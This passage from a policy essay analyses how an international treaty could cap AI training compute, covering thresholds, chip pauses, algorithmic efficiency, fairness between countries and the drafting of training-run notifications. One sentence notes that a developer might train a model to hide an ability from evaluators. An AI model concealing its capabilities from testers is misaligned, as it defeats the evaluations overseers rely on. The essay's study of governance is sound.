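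If a developer broke the conditions, the agency could withdraw the developer's licence. The developer would then have to stop both training and serving customers on those chips, which is a much more serious threat than anything in the Accord. For runs below the cap, a duty to notify like the one in EU law would be enough.

Amodei now asks for a national law with some of the same mechanisms. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that government agencies or licensed third parties test frontier models, and that regulators have the power to block training. Diario TI reports that he would rather tie that power to a model's capabilities than to a compute cap, but an agency that can block training on those grounds has most of what it needs to block training that exceeds a cap. He prefers regulation to a voluntary agreement because, as he wrote in September, it "covers even those who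 are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*).

### Developers that move or publish their weights

If a licensing law covers only data centres on the country's territory, a developer can escape it by renting chips abroad. If the law also covers the country's companies and citizens wherever they work, the developer would have to reincorporate elsewhere and replace much of its staff to escape. Export rules can close part of the remaining gap, and Amodei wants chip controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres to accompany any domestic law. A treaty would probably need all of these rules. Even then a developer might leave, but it would have to find tens of thousands of chips and the power to run them in a country outside the treaty, and other governments would probably notice.

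Open-weight models are harder to regulate because once a developer publishes a model's weights (its learned parameters), anyone can download a copy. A law can require tests before publication, but regulators cannot recall the copies afterwards.

Publishing a model also makes its training compute harder to count. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer publishes a model that took 8 × 10²⁴. A second company downloads it and trains it for another 4 × 10²⁴. The resulting model has used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although neither company crossed the threshold by itself. The law therefore has to make the second company count the compute used to train the original model. Enforcement would still have gaps, because Scher and colleagues would leave up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s can add about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, which is small compared with the original run but enough for a good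 deal of post-training.

States could go further and ban publishing the weights of models above some threshold. The American Conservative argues that open models may be the most serious long-term competition for companies that keep their weights secret, so those companies would gain from such a ban. According to Willison, Anthropic has said that it never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

### What part companies should take in the talks

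Negotiators need company engineers to advise them on questions such as whether someone could forge a training log or how long a cluster takes to shut down. But these advisers may recommend definitions that suit their employers. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation in June 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. Amodei's preference for capability thresholds may be right, but it would also leave Anthropic free to keep using more compute.

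Officials can reduce the problem by asking several companies the same written questions and having their own technical staff check the answers. They should ask small and open-weight developers too. The White House met the largest companies in August to discuss its rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy with rules they could not see.

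Companies could also attend as observers, without speaking for a government. They might spot an unworkable clause before it reached the final text. But they would hear the other government's negotiating position and perhaps a competitor's secrets, and they could start lobbying against a draft before officials finished it. It would be safer to admit them only to technical sessions, with a fixed agenda and an antitrust lawyer in the room.

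Finally, companies could sign their own commitments alongside the treaty, such as promising to preserve their training logs and open their sites from the day that governments sign, since national laws could take years. But each company would have a conflict of interest because it would judge its own compliance, and it could leave if complying became more burdensome. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in September that outside auditing would stay "company-controlled" until the companies had settled their measures and made them public. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that the supervisors who sit inside banks are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

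Developers will probably face more pressure to leave as they sell shares to the public. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November, after warning investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Governments could therefore include in each company's commitment a date when a licence condition will replace it. Directors who had to explain an idle cluster to shareholders could then point to a legal duty that their competitors would soon share.

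## Choosing what to limit and where to set the threshold

A treaty could limit the computation used in a single training run, in all the stages that produce a model, or in a whole country. It could also limit the speed of a cluster or the production of chips. Negotiators should settle which of these to limit before they argue about a number, because 10²⁶ FLOP is a generous limit for one training run but far too low for a country.

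### The object of the limit

Most laws and proposals limit the compute used in a single training run, because a developer can estimate that total in advance. But a developer could get around the limit by stopping at 90% of the cap, saving the model, and starting what it calls a new run from the saved copy. To prevent this, an agreement has to apply the limit to the model and count every operation that went into it, including post-training.

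From outside, much post-training looks like inference. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the good ones. Writing the answers can take most of the computation. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effect of extra inference on governance depends crucially on whether developers use it to serve customers or to train models inside the lab. To verify a separate limit on post-training, inspectors would therefore need to see what the computation is for. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a scheme in which American and Chinese inspectors enter frontier AI companies and read their messages, code and records of chip use. Inspectors with that access could probably verify limits on post-training, but governments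 may find such access much harder to accept than a count of chips.

A cap on cluster speed, in FLOP/s, is easier to check because speed depends mainly on how many chips are in one place. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP in a year takes about 8,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak, so a ban on larger clusters would make a training run of that size take at least a year. But it would also break up the large data centres that serve customers.

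One way around this is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests replacing the cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with connections at internet speeds of around 100 megabytes a second. A stricter version would use devices on the cables to verify that traffic stays below 100 kilobytes a second. Chatbots can still run under either limit because they mostly send text. Training chips, however, must exchange corrections to the model's parameters many thousands of times in a large run. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of corrections at 16 bits each is 200 gigabytes, which takes half a second to send over the existing cables, 33 minutes at 100 megabytes a second and 23 days at 100 kilobytes a second.

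Developers can spread one training run over distant sites (distributed training) by compressing the corrections and sending them less often. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. It also finds no published analysis of which bandwidth limit would stop frontier training and still permit legitimate scientific computing.

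A cap on a country's total compute use would cover large runs, small experiments and inference. But it cannot replace a cap on each run, because any total high enough to allow a cloud industry would also allow a record-breaking model. Google alone had the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s in late 2025. If it could link them all and run them at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten days.

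Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into research to make models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research and 19% to serve customers. Auditors would verify the split, and the company would then move most of the research compute to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. They think that is probably too short a delay to prevent a disaster. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal from the same organisation, the AI Futures Project, includes a temporary rule that companies use all their compute for inference. Limiting the share is a poor substitute for limiting the amount if a company's total compute keeps growing, because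 15% of its compute two years from now may be more than it uses for research today.

### Stopping the supply of training chips

Growth in the stock of chips also makes cheating faster, as Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows with a model of two countries that both pause. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, lets the follower advance in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

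The second term represents ideas that spread from the leader. δ is about 0.106, so these ideas close roughly a tenth of the gap each month. Compute doubles every six months even while both sides keep the pause. If the follower starts six months behind and cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. If it waits until month 24 to cheat, it has far more chips and needs only 5.74 months.

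The leader therefore has less and less time to respond. Under Gan's assumptions, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth once the window falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones that point to month 31.8. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they rest on assumed values for how much each country gains from the pause. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figures. If a cap doesn't limit chip production, both sides keep accumulating idle training capacity.

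The "hardwired pause" would shut off that growth. David Krueger of the University of Montreal explains in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) that factories would stop making chips that can train models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. Thieves and smugglers could not use these chips to train a new model either. Krueger is one of more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions who published the full report on the pause as a working paper in early October 2026.

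In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday describe new chips that would restrict certain operations required for training but not for inference. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, describes the strictest version, in which the manufacturer builds the parameters of one approved model into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but developers replace their models so often that the chips soon go out of date. A pause would remove that drawback and make the chips more attractive to buy.

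Governments would also have to find and register the existing chips, check that nobody trains on them, and retire them as the new ones arrive. According to the article, the pause could last ten years or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. The article assumes that Washington and Beijing both want a pause, provided each can verify that the other is pausing. The English text in Mint also suggests that states could keep some training chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research.

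Krueger reports that the team's analysis suggests governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the missing 0.1% would be about 20,000. A cheat who gathered 20,000 H100-class chips in one place would need almost four years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP but only a day and a half to perform 10²⁴. The estimate is therefore reassuring for a limit meant to prevent models much larger than today's, but not for a ban on training at 10²⁴ FLOP.

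A pause on production probably deals with hardware better than any other limit here, but it also places the heaviest burden on the chip industry and its host governments. Eichengreen and his co-authors concede that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stop them. A pause would also take years to have its full effect, because existing chips could still train a forbidden model. States would need a cap on training runs in the meantime.

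### The published numbers

Scher and colleagues set a strict threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, above which training is illegal, and a monitored threshold of 10²² FLOP. Runs between the two need approval and supervision. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a ban above 10²⁷ FLOP in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and California's of 10²⁶, from a 2025 law known as SB 53, fall between these two bans.

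| Training compute (FLOP) | Source | Effect of exceeding it | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues, monitored threshold | Run needs approval and supervision | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues, strict threshold | Training prohibited | 5 years | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Developer must notify the Commission and evaluate the model | 50 years | 3 days |
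| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | Developer must publish a transparency report and report serious incidents | 500 years | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre | Training prohibited | 5,000 years | 290 days |

The times assume that the chips achieve 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Fithian says in the Nautilus interview that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in four months. Chips two and a half times as fast, roughly the speed of Nvidia's next generation, would perform 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in six months. By this rough estimate, one of the largest known runs is near Aguirre's limit and at least several hundred times MIRI's.

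Scher and colleagues choose a low threshold because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and they think a threshold that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They also expect better algorithms to make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP much more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. Their strict threshold would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), neither of which was the most capable model of its day. People could keep using existing models.

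*AI breakout time*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that current models already help researchers build their successors, so going from 80% to 100% of a dangerous capability takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. If the treaty stops everyone close to the danger, a violator needs little time to reach it. A lower cap gives the other parties longer to notice and react.

One argument for a high threshold is that inspectors may not find small data centres. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A hidden site of that size could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in three days, but would need more than nine months for 10²⁶ and about eight years for 10²⁷. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as a threshold falls, the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement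 to fail. More companies and states can also break a lower limit, so it costs more to enforce.

A high threshold also interferes less with ordinary work. Universities and companies train models for weather forecasting, medicine and other narrow tasks, and some of these models would need permission under MIRI's lower threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) accepts that some runs with small budgets or narrow, safe purposes should go ahead, but inspectors would then have to verify that a supposed weather model really is one. With a threshold of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷, few of these developers would be subject to inspection.

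MIRI's small-cluster rule shows why compute thresholds and hardware limits have to be set together. Sixteen H100s can pass the monitored threshold in 18 days without anyone knowing. The strict threshold is fairly safe from one such cluster, which would need about five years to pass it, but ten of them, secretly linked, would reach it in six months with chips costing about $5 million at 2025 prices.

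The argument over numbers reflects a disagreement about how long safety research will take. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes developers can build advanced AI safely. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably an international deal. A slowdown that long requires a cap well below the current frontier. If the main goal is to stop a sudden leap, a cap near today's largest runs may be enough, and it is much more likely to survive negotiation. A threshold of 10²⁴ makes little sense for governments that won't accept intrusive searches.

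### How a fixed cap loses its force

As algorithms improve, a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years:

effective compute = cap × *r*ᵗ

Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer would have needed at the start to reach the same capability. If it grows by a factor of *r* each year, it grows tenfold in log 10 ÷ log *r* years. That takes 2.1 years if *r* is three, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, and 1.3 years if *r* is six.

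Estimates of the rate are uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), found that the compute needed for a given level of text prediction had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That translates into 2.8 times a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. They measured pre-training, so gains from post-training come on top, and a negotiator should probably plan for six times as well as three. For a cap fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP, the rates imply very different treaties:

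| Years after the cap starts | 1.8 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.9 × 10²⁸ | 6 × 10³¹ |

The ten-year figures should not be taken literally. Some improvements may work only in very large models, and a cap would stop researchers from trying them at that scale. Still, the table shows why the length of the hardwired pause depends on training efficiency.

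Even with this leak, a cap slows AI progress. Suppose that without one, developers use four times as much compute each year (the growth Gan assumes for the total stock) while algorithms improve threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. With a cap at today's level, it grows only threefold. Because capability rises with the logarithm of compute, progress is about 2.3 times slower under the cap, or 1.8 times slower if algorithms improve sixfold. An older forum discussion, *Is pausing AI possible*, includes a guess that a strictly enforced threshold would slow AI by a factor of two to four, and these results are close to the low end of that range.

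Setting the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁷ adds a one-off delay, which lasts until better algorithms make up the factor of a thousand. That takes 6.3 years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year and 3.9 years if it grows sixfold each year.

The parties could instead lower the cap every year to offset the gains. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a 10²⁴ cap would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. Sixteen H100s can do that much in a week, so the cap would soon apply to clusters that inspectors have no realistic way to find. This is the best argument for MIRI's restrictions on algorithm research, though they are intrusive. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists limiting algorithmic progress and inference among the powers that authorities may need.

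*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also warns that a training cap leaves out inference. A treaty could count the inference a developer uses to produce training data, but counting what customers use would limit the whole AI economy, which few governments would accept. The hardwired pause would deliberately let inference grow, so more copies of approved models could work, including on the search for better algorithms. It relies on the shortage of training chips to keep those discoveries from being used to train new models.

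Compute is harder to count when models are distilled. Suppose a developer trains a small model under a 10²⁴ FLOP cap, using text from an existing 10²⁷ FLOP model (the teacher). If the treaty counts all of the teacher's training compute toward the small model's total, it bans almost every distilled model, including harmless ones. If it counts none, the abilities of banned models can reappear in legal ones. A middle course is to count only the operations the teacher used to write the text. A teacher that uses 200 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) needs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a trillion tokens take 4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 40% of a 10²⁴ cap but only 0.04% of a 10²⁷ cap.

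ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats distillation as one part of "drafting", or following American work closely, as a cyclist rides behind another to save energy. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. A cap that stops the leader also leaves followers with fewer new models to learn from. But followers can still copy the older models, so a treaty that ignores distillation would probably let them catch up with those models.

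Distributed training is not yet as serious a loophole. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is already six times MIRI's monitored threshold but only 6% of its strict one. If distributed training keeps improving, the assumption that small clusters are harmless will become false before the cap becomes ineffective.

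### Equal limits for unequal countries

The effect of a uniform cap on each party depends on how many chips that party has. Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Suppose country A has 10 million H100-class chips and country B has 1 million, all running at 40% of their peak.

| Rule | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run | Up to about 1,260 runs of that size a year | Up to about 126 |
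| Equal national total of 1 million training chips | Must idle or convert 9 million | Changes nothing |
| At most 15% of chips for capabilities research | 1.5 million chips | 150,000 chips |

An equal cap on each training run gives both countries the same maximum model size. But A can run ten times as many experiments, find better algorithms sooner and build a more capable model under the same cap. Washington could accept this, while Beijing would see the treaty as protecting an American advantage. An equal cap on each country's total compute reverses their positions, because only A has to give anything up. The 15% rule restricts both countries in the same proportion and keeps the ratio between them at ten to one.

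The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gives some reason to worry about fixed ratios. It allowed Britain, the United States and Japan battleships in the proportion 5:5:3. Japanese naval officers resented the lower figure, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving. A ratio based on today's chip stocks would probably provoke the same complaint from China as its own chip industry grows.

In Gan's model, equal compute also makes a follower harder to deter. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If American negotiators loosened export controls to make a deal fairer, they would also need stricter inspections to keep it safe, and Beijing dislikes foreign inspections.

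The height of the cap also affects fairness. At 10²⁷, the cap would constrain American developers first. At 10²⁴, neither country could train another model at the current frontier's scale, but American companies would keep the stronger models they already have. As algorithms improve, both countries could eventually match those models under the cap. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would cede the American lead.

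A workable agreement might combine a single cap per training run for everyone with separate ceilings on training chips that slowly converge. Country A would convert training chips to inference in stages while country B built up to an agreed level. The hardwired pause would also lead to equality if both sides retired all their training chips outside the shared preserves, and the ratio between their stocks would matter only until then. In either case the early years would be the hardest, since A would still have most of the capacity to break out of the deal.

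### Using capability tests with a compute cap

Because compute is only a rough proxy for danger, several proposals would regulate what models can do. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that cross one would have to move resources away from the riskiest work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI may become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

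OpenAI has also published how its models' perplexity improved over time and proposed using this measure, which falls between compute and capability, to pace development, thezvi reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects gains from better algorithms, and a developer can check it during pre-training and stop at an agreed score. But both governments would have to trust the same test text, which the developer must not have trained on, and the score captures little of what post-training adds.

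A threshold could also be based on a developer's revenue and spending. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the full licensing scheme in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. This kind of threshold spares small firms in domestic law, but it would be easy to evade in a treaty because a state laboratory may have no revenue and can hide its budget.

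Tests of a finished model come too late to prevent its training, and their results are easier to dispute than a compute threshold. Rival governments can at least agree on what 10²⁵ operations means, but a model may do badly on a test because the tester asked the wrong questions or because the developer trained it to hide an ability.

Compute thresholds and capability tests work better together if they serve separate purposes. A strict compute threshold sets the limit before training starts. Below it, developers test the model at fixed points, for instance each time its training compute doubles, and stop if it shows an ability on an agreed list. Passing the tests never permits a developer to exceed the limit. This rule catches some dangerous small models and prevents governments from using favourable test scores to justify larger training runs. It also blocks large models that would be safe,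 so their developers will press for exceptions from the start.

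## Writing the duty to notify training runs

A duty to declare large training runs doesn't stop anyone from training, so it is the easiest duty in a compute agreement to accept. It also makes a cap easier to enforce, because inspectors who know where and when a run should happen can treat any other large run as suspicious. The duty covers ordinary, lawful work, unlike the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026.

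### Existing and proposed rules for AI

The closest working model is the EU AI Act. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate total training compute before pre-training starts. The notice gives that estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. An error of up to 30% is allowed.

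The two weeks run from the day the developer knows the model will cross the threshold, not from the start of training. Suppose a developer decides on 1 March to train such a model, starts on 3 March and notifies the Commission on 15 March. By then, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak have performed about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the threshold. That delay is acceptable to a regulator who wants to supervise the finished model, but a government that wants to check a cap needs the notice before training starts.

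The duty's effectiveness is hard to judge since the Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026. Notices go through a confidential platform, so outsiders can't see how many arrived or how late. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. They covered safety, security, outside evaluations and training data. Neither account mentions a late notification or a disputed compute count, so the two-week limit has apparently not been tested publicly.

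One group of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Some may have had only older models, whose summaries are not due until August 2027. Still, there were enough of these companies to suggest that companies do not fulfill a duty to disclose until somebody asks them to.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report planned as well as current training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and how they protected the resulting weights. It also covered owners of clusters with a peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that looked six months ahead, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. The six-month forecast would still be useful in a treaty because it would give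 inspectors time to plan without revealing the exact day a run starts.

A draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two leaders of MIRI, would require much more. Under Article IV, which covers training, states would report every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) before the run starts. The report would include all the training code and an estimate of the compute, and ISIA staff would get supervised access to the data. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked. It could also demand copies of the model during training and order a pause.

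The ISIA would keep this information to itself unless it decided that a declared run broke the treaty. It would then give all the parties enough information to judge for themselves. This protects secrets well, but neither the United States nor China would see the other's ordinary declarations. Each would have to take the agency's silence as evidence that the other was complying.

The ISIA's report is in effect a licence application. That makes sense for a treaty that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, since the code for runs below that limit is seldom a developer's most valuable secret. The code for a 10²⁶ FLOP run may well be, and few companies would hand it over.

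### Notices between nuclear rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other at least 24 hours before they launched a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads should land. It stays valid for four days, so a short delay needs no new notice. It does not describe the missile's design or the purpose of the test. Both sides gain from the agreement because neither wants the other to mistake a test for an attack.

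New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, required much more information. The two governments exchanged full data on their forces twice a year and notified each other of changes in between, usually within five days. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. By early 2023 the two sides had exchanged about 25,000 notices, an average of nearly six a day.

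Under the treaty, each side also disclosed warhead numbers without revealing warhead designs. Each declared how many warheads were on each missile, and inspectors could pick a missile at short notice and count them. The host could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A compute treaty could likewise require disclosure of how many operations a training run takes while letting the training recipe stay secret.

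Russia suspended New START in February 2023, citing US support for Ukraine, and stopped sending notifications, although it promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States then withheld its own data, according to NTI, a nuclear-risk research organisation. The exchanges stopped for reasons that had little to do with how well the notices were written. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The United States would probably have known if inspections and data exchanges had continued.

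New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year without verification, and Trump called this a good idea but apparently never replied. On 17 February, a senior State Department official said he knew of no informal agreement to keep to the limits (RFE/RL's *New START*). No successor was under active negotiation at the time, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). But when Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. Short notices that protect both sides from an accident may continue after a dispute ends a detailed data exchange, so it would be sensible to put training notifications and the cap in separate agreements.

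### The clause, field by field

The government should make the declaration, since it is the party to the treaty, though the developer will supply most of the contents. The other side learns from the declaration whom to hold responsible. A government will hesitate to name a military laboratory, and a company may not want rivals to know that it has started a run. The clause can therefore let the state identify the operator by a code and give the name only to a joint inspectorate. The clause should also cover state bodies. The draft treaty's wording, which covers the state and "any entity within its jurisdiction", is a better template than the EU duty, which applies only to developers that put a model on the EU market. If a developer rents chips abroad, both governments should declare the run under one shared number.

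A developer should have to give notice when the total compute it plans to use for a model exceeds the monitored threshold. Like a cap, this trigger should apply to the model rather than the run, since the purpose of a notice is to let the other side know that a model of this size is coming. Developers will worry that a loose definition of training would force them to declare their research as well. The EU guidelines offer a workable list of what counts, which includes pre-training, post-training and the generation of private synthetic data (training material produced by a model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments whose results it discards, and the training of a teacher model used in distillation.

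Because estimates of training compute can be 30% too low, the clause should require notice whenever the estimate plus 30% exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, any estimate above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would require notice.

How much warning the other side needs depends on how it will use the notice. A day is enough to prevent a false alarm, but arranging a visit to a data centre takes weeks. Thirty days seems reasonable for a frontier run. Developers will object to the delay. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, leaving 50,000 chips idle for 30 days would cost $72 million. The actual loss should be smaller, because the chips can serve customers in the meantime and the developer can file while it is still building the cluster. To avoid revealing the exact start date, the notice can give a window of a few days, as notices under the missile agreement do. If nobody objects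 by the end of the 30 days, the developer should be free to start the run. Unlimited extensions like the ISIA's would turn the notice into a request for permission.

The planned compute shows the other government how large the model could be and whether the training run would stay under the cap. It also reveals something about the developer's budget and ambitions. The state could declare a ceiling to the other government and share the exact estimate only with the inspectorate. The ceiling should be no more than double the estimate, or developers would always declare the highest legal figure.

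The inspectorate should ask for the estimate to be calculated with the formula based on chips and running time and, for a standard language model, also with the rule of six operations per parameter per token. If the results differ widely, something is wrong. But the parameter and token counts are part of the recipe, so they belong in a sealed annex. The state can give the other government a digital fingerprint of the annex, a short code computed from the file. The code doesn't reveal the file's contents, but it no longer matches if anyone edits the file. If a dispute later forces the state to open the annex, the other government can use the code to confirm that it is the original. Inspectors would still have to check whether the original was true.

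Chips and sites are probably the most sensitive fields. They show the other side where a country's computing power is and how much of it one run can use, which would also help a saboteur. China also worries that a list of chip models could show Washington which chips got past US export controls. The notice can instead state capacity in H100-equivalents and identify the site by its number in a confidential register. The full version of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a register that lists the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of chips and is updated at least every 90 days. China would probably also want a promise that nobody will use the register to enforce export controls, and Washington would find that hard to give.

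Training rarely goes exactly to plan, so the clause has to define which changes matter. The other side needs to know about a higher total, more chips or a new site. It has no need to know why a run stopped for a week, and a developer would hate to advertise a failure. The notice should therefore give new quantities and no reasons. Increases should need notice in advance, while the state can report delays and reductions within five days. Ordinary adjustments to the training method need no notice at all. (Under the draft treaty, the ISIA would approve a set of small modifications beforehand, and developers would report each one they used.)

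The closing report gives the actual compute and the date when training ended. The other side can then compare these with the plan, and it knows what total to count from if anyone trains the model further. The report also reveals that a new model exists before it is on sale, which costs the developer some surprise. The state can limit this by giving the other government only the total and the month. The inspectorate would also get a fingerprint of the finished weights, so that a developer who resumes training can't pass off the old model as a new one.

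### A specimen notice

Suppose a treaty requires notice of training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and bans those above 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer in country A plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 50,000 H100-class chips. All the details below are invented.

| Field | Sent to country B | Held by the joint inspectorate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declarant | Government of A, for operator A-07 | Developer's name and a contact |
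| Date of notice | 1 March 2027 | Same |
| Start | Between 31 March and 3 April | 31 March |
| Planned compute | At most 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁵ for pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ for post-training |
| Method | Fingerprint of the sealed annex | Sealed annex: 450 billion parameters, 30 trillion tokens, 40% utilisation |
| Chips | At most 50,000 H100-equivalents | Chip models and serial numbers |
| Site | Registered facility A-3 | Address and building |
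| Expected end | Second quarter of 2027 | 28 May |
| Closing report | Due within 14 days of the end | Same, with a fingerprint of the weights |

Country B can check whether the numbers are consistent. At 40% of their peak, 50,000 chips perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days and the declared ceiling in 87. If A had declared only 5,000 chips, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 19 months, and B would have good reason to ask where the other chips were. The inspectorate can also check the pre-training estimate by multiplying 6 × 450 billion × 30 trillion, which gives 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, very close to the figure from the chips.

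Suppose that on day 30 the developer wants to add 25,000 chips. The run's total compute stays the same, but it will finish on day 49 instead of day 58. Country A has to send an amendment before the developer connects the new chips. If it could wait until five days after that, the larger cluster would have performed another 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the notification threshold.

### Split runs, late notices and disputed counts

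The EU guidelines already cover developers that split a training run to stay below the notification threshold, because everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run starts counts as part of the same model. Training two models separately and merging them doesn't avoid the threshold either. If each took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the merged model's total is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer has to notify.

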